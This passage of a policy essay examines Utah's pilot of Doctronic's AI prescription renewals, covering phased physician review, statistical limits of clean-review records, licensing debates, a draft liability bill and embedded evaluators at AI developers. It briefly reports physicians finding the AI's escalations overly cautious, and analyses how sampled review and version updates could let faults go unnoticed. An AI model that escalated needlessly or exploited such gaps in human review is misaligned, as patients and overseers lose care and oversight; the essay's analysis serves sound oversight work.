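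Officials gave a better reply in their May memorandum, which was that much ordinary care falls short of the board's description. Covering physicians often approve renewals from a queue without much review, and Utah's pharmacists can give some emergency refills without a prescriber. Yet officials concede in the same memorandum that a full medical record matters most in long-term illness, which is Doctronic's main business. The office chose not to require access to that record. Instead, Doctronic would have to recommend that patients share it or book a free video appointment, and record why patients declined. Requiring access would have shut out many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate and may gain the most from easy renewals.

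The memorandum also proposed treating the riskier drugs separately:

- **Flecainide**, a heart rhythm drug, would come off the list.
- **Three drugs that prevent clots** would require questions about bleeding before every renewal, a physician's visit after about 90 days and current laboratory results.
- **Long-term prednisone**, a steroid, would require a physician's visit at day 60 and every three months after that.
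- **Chlorthalidone**, a blood pressure drug, would require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

Elsewhere, the memorandum defends the pilot on the grounds that its list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The new blood tests suggest the exclusion was incomplete. They also bring the pilot closer to residency, where a resident's independence depends on the task.

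The American College of Physicians (2026) objected that agreement rates alone can't establish safety. It wants independent, peer-reviewed tests of whether the AI misses important problems. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendations too much, which would inflate the agreement rate. Physicians may also have a legal reason to go along with an AI. In an experiment described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), 56% of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, compared with 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed.

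John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. That is too strong as a general claim, because a patient who can't get an appointment and runs out of pills is also at risk. The pilot was meant to show which risk is greater, but it can't until someone measures what happens to patients.

### What 250 clean reviews would show

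If physicians had reviewed 250 independent decisions and found no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 3 divided by 250, or 1.2%. At 10,000 decisions a month, that rate would mean about 120 errors.

The bound is looser for approvals, the decisions that matter most. If the AI approves 72% of requests, 250 decisions include only about 180 renewals, and the upper bound on unsafe renewals is 1.7%. The list also covers nine drug classes, from eye drops to antidepressants, and a clean overall record might contain few cases from the most dangerous class, drugs that prevent clots, which accounts for only five of the 192 drugs.

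| Decisions reviewed without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 7 (the clot-prevention class, if patients used every drug equally) | 35% |
| 28 (one class, if all nine had equal shares) | 10% |
| 250 (phase 1) | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (phases 1 and 2) | 0.24% |

The rule as Medical Economics described it, with 250 reviews per class, would therefore be far more informative. It would require 2,250 reviews in total, which is not many for a service intended to serve a whole state.

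### A resident and a system that can change overnight

A clean record of 250 decisions would be weak evidence about a resident too, but the supervisor has also talked to the resident, seen them deal with patients who fit no guideline, and noticed whether they admit mistakes. Human competence tends to carry over from one kind of case to another, so someone who handles a hundred varied cases sensibly will probably handle the next one well. An AI system's competence can be more uneven, so success with 100 cholesterol prescriptions is weaker evidence of how it will handle the first unusual patient on a blood thinner.

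A resident also changes little from one day to the next. Doctronic's proposal promises regular updates, but its three phases are based on the number of patients rather than the version of the software. After seeing how many escalations physicians had considered overly cautious, one of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. This might help many patients, but it would also change which requests the system renews and which it escalates, so the earlier reviews would no longer show how often it approves something it shouldn't.

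A resident who misunderstands a drug interaction may harm a few patients before someone notices, but the same misunderstanding in an AI affects everyone who takes both drugs, perhaps on the same day. The review in Phase 3 could easily miss it. If a new fault affects ten renewals in a month, a random 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. Even if the sample includes one, the reviewer still has to spot the error.

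Evaluators can give software the same case twice, an advantage they don't have with residents. Doctronic logs every decision and could run each new version on all the old cases before releasing it. Physicians would need to read only the cases where the answer changed, plus some invented ones designed to catch dangerous mistakes. A sensible rule would send a new version back to phase 1 if it changed more than a few answers, but only for the affected drug classes.

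### Should an AI have a medical licence?

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that he doesn't oppose AI prescribing but thinks it should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Bressman called the state's approach a flawed regulatory playbook.

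Utah's slides include a model closer to what he describes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards. A bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let AI count as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs, if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it. Neither plan could work quickly, because both depend on the FDA, and an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press (2026) in July that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots.

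The American College of Physicians objects that AI should support physicians' judgement, not replace it, and that someone must be accountable for every clinical decision. Licensing an AI is a poor way to provide that accountability. A board can fine a doctor, suspend them or end their career, and that prospect makes doctors careful. Suspending an AI's licence takes the product off the market, but its developers can return with a new version under another name.

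A medical licence also covers far more than its holder can safely do. The law mostly trusts doctors to stay within their competence, and hospitals and insurers would soon resist a psychiatrist who took up heart surgery. An AI system needs its limits written down, so residency seems a better model than the licence that follows it, with a separate decision for each activity and each major version of the system.

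Under Utah's draft bill of 24 November, which Nonalgorithmic describes in detail, whoever controls an AI system that acts before a clinician's review would count as a health care provider, and patients could sue them for malpractice. The bill would not license the AI itself. It defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider judging each output before it reaches the patient, with enough time and information to reject it. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, doesn't count. By that definition, phases 2 and 3 of the Doctronic pilot have no meaningful review, and such a system could run only under a temporary agreement with the state.

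In October, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three more pilots that could eventually run without human review. One covers first prescriptions for acne, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). Mello had warned of this kind of expansion, although she considers most of Doctronic's drugs low risk. In residency, choosing a first treatment would be a separate activity, and a good record on renewals would not be enough to qualify a resident for it.

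### Evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, two AI developers brought outside evaluators into their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

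| | METR at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they may see | Roughly what an employee can | What falls within each organisation's agreed scope |
| What they may publish | Their own reports, which Anthropic can't veto | Their own findings |
| What the company may do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

This is a big improvement on a week of testing before a release. Someone who stays for months can see how a developer chose its tests, which results it left out and what changed between versions. An agreed scope is weaker than general access, because a problem may lie outside it. A delayed warning that arrives after a model's release also can't affect the decision to release it. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

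But embedded evaluators examine the developer's work, much as an accreditor inspects a hospital. They don't supervise the model as a senior doctor supervises a resident, reading the order before the nurse gives the drug and cancelling it if necessary. Embedded evaluators with the same access at Doctronic could find out whether the company had released a new version without checking it on old cases, or whether its physicians were approving renewals in ten seconds each, but someone else would still have to read the renewals.
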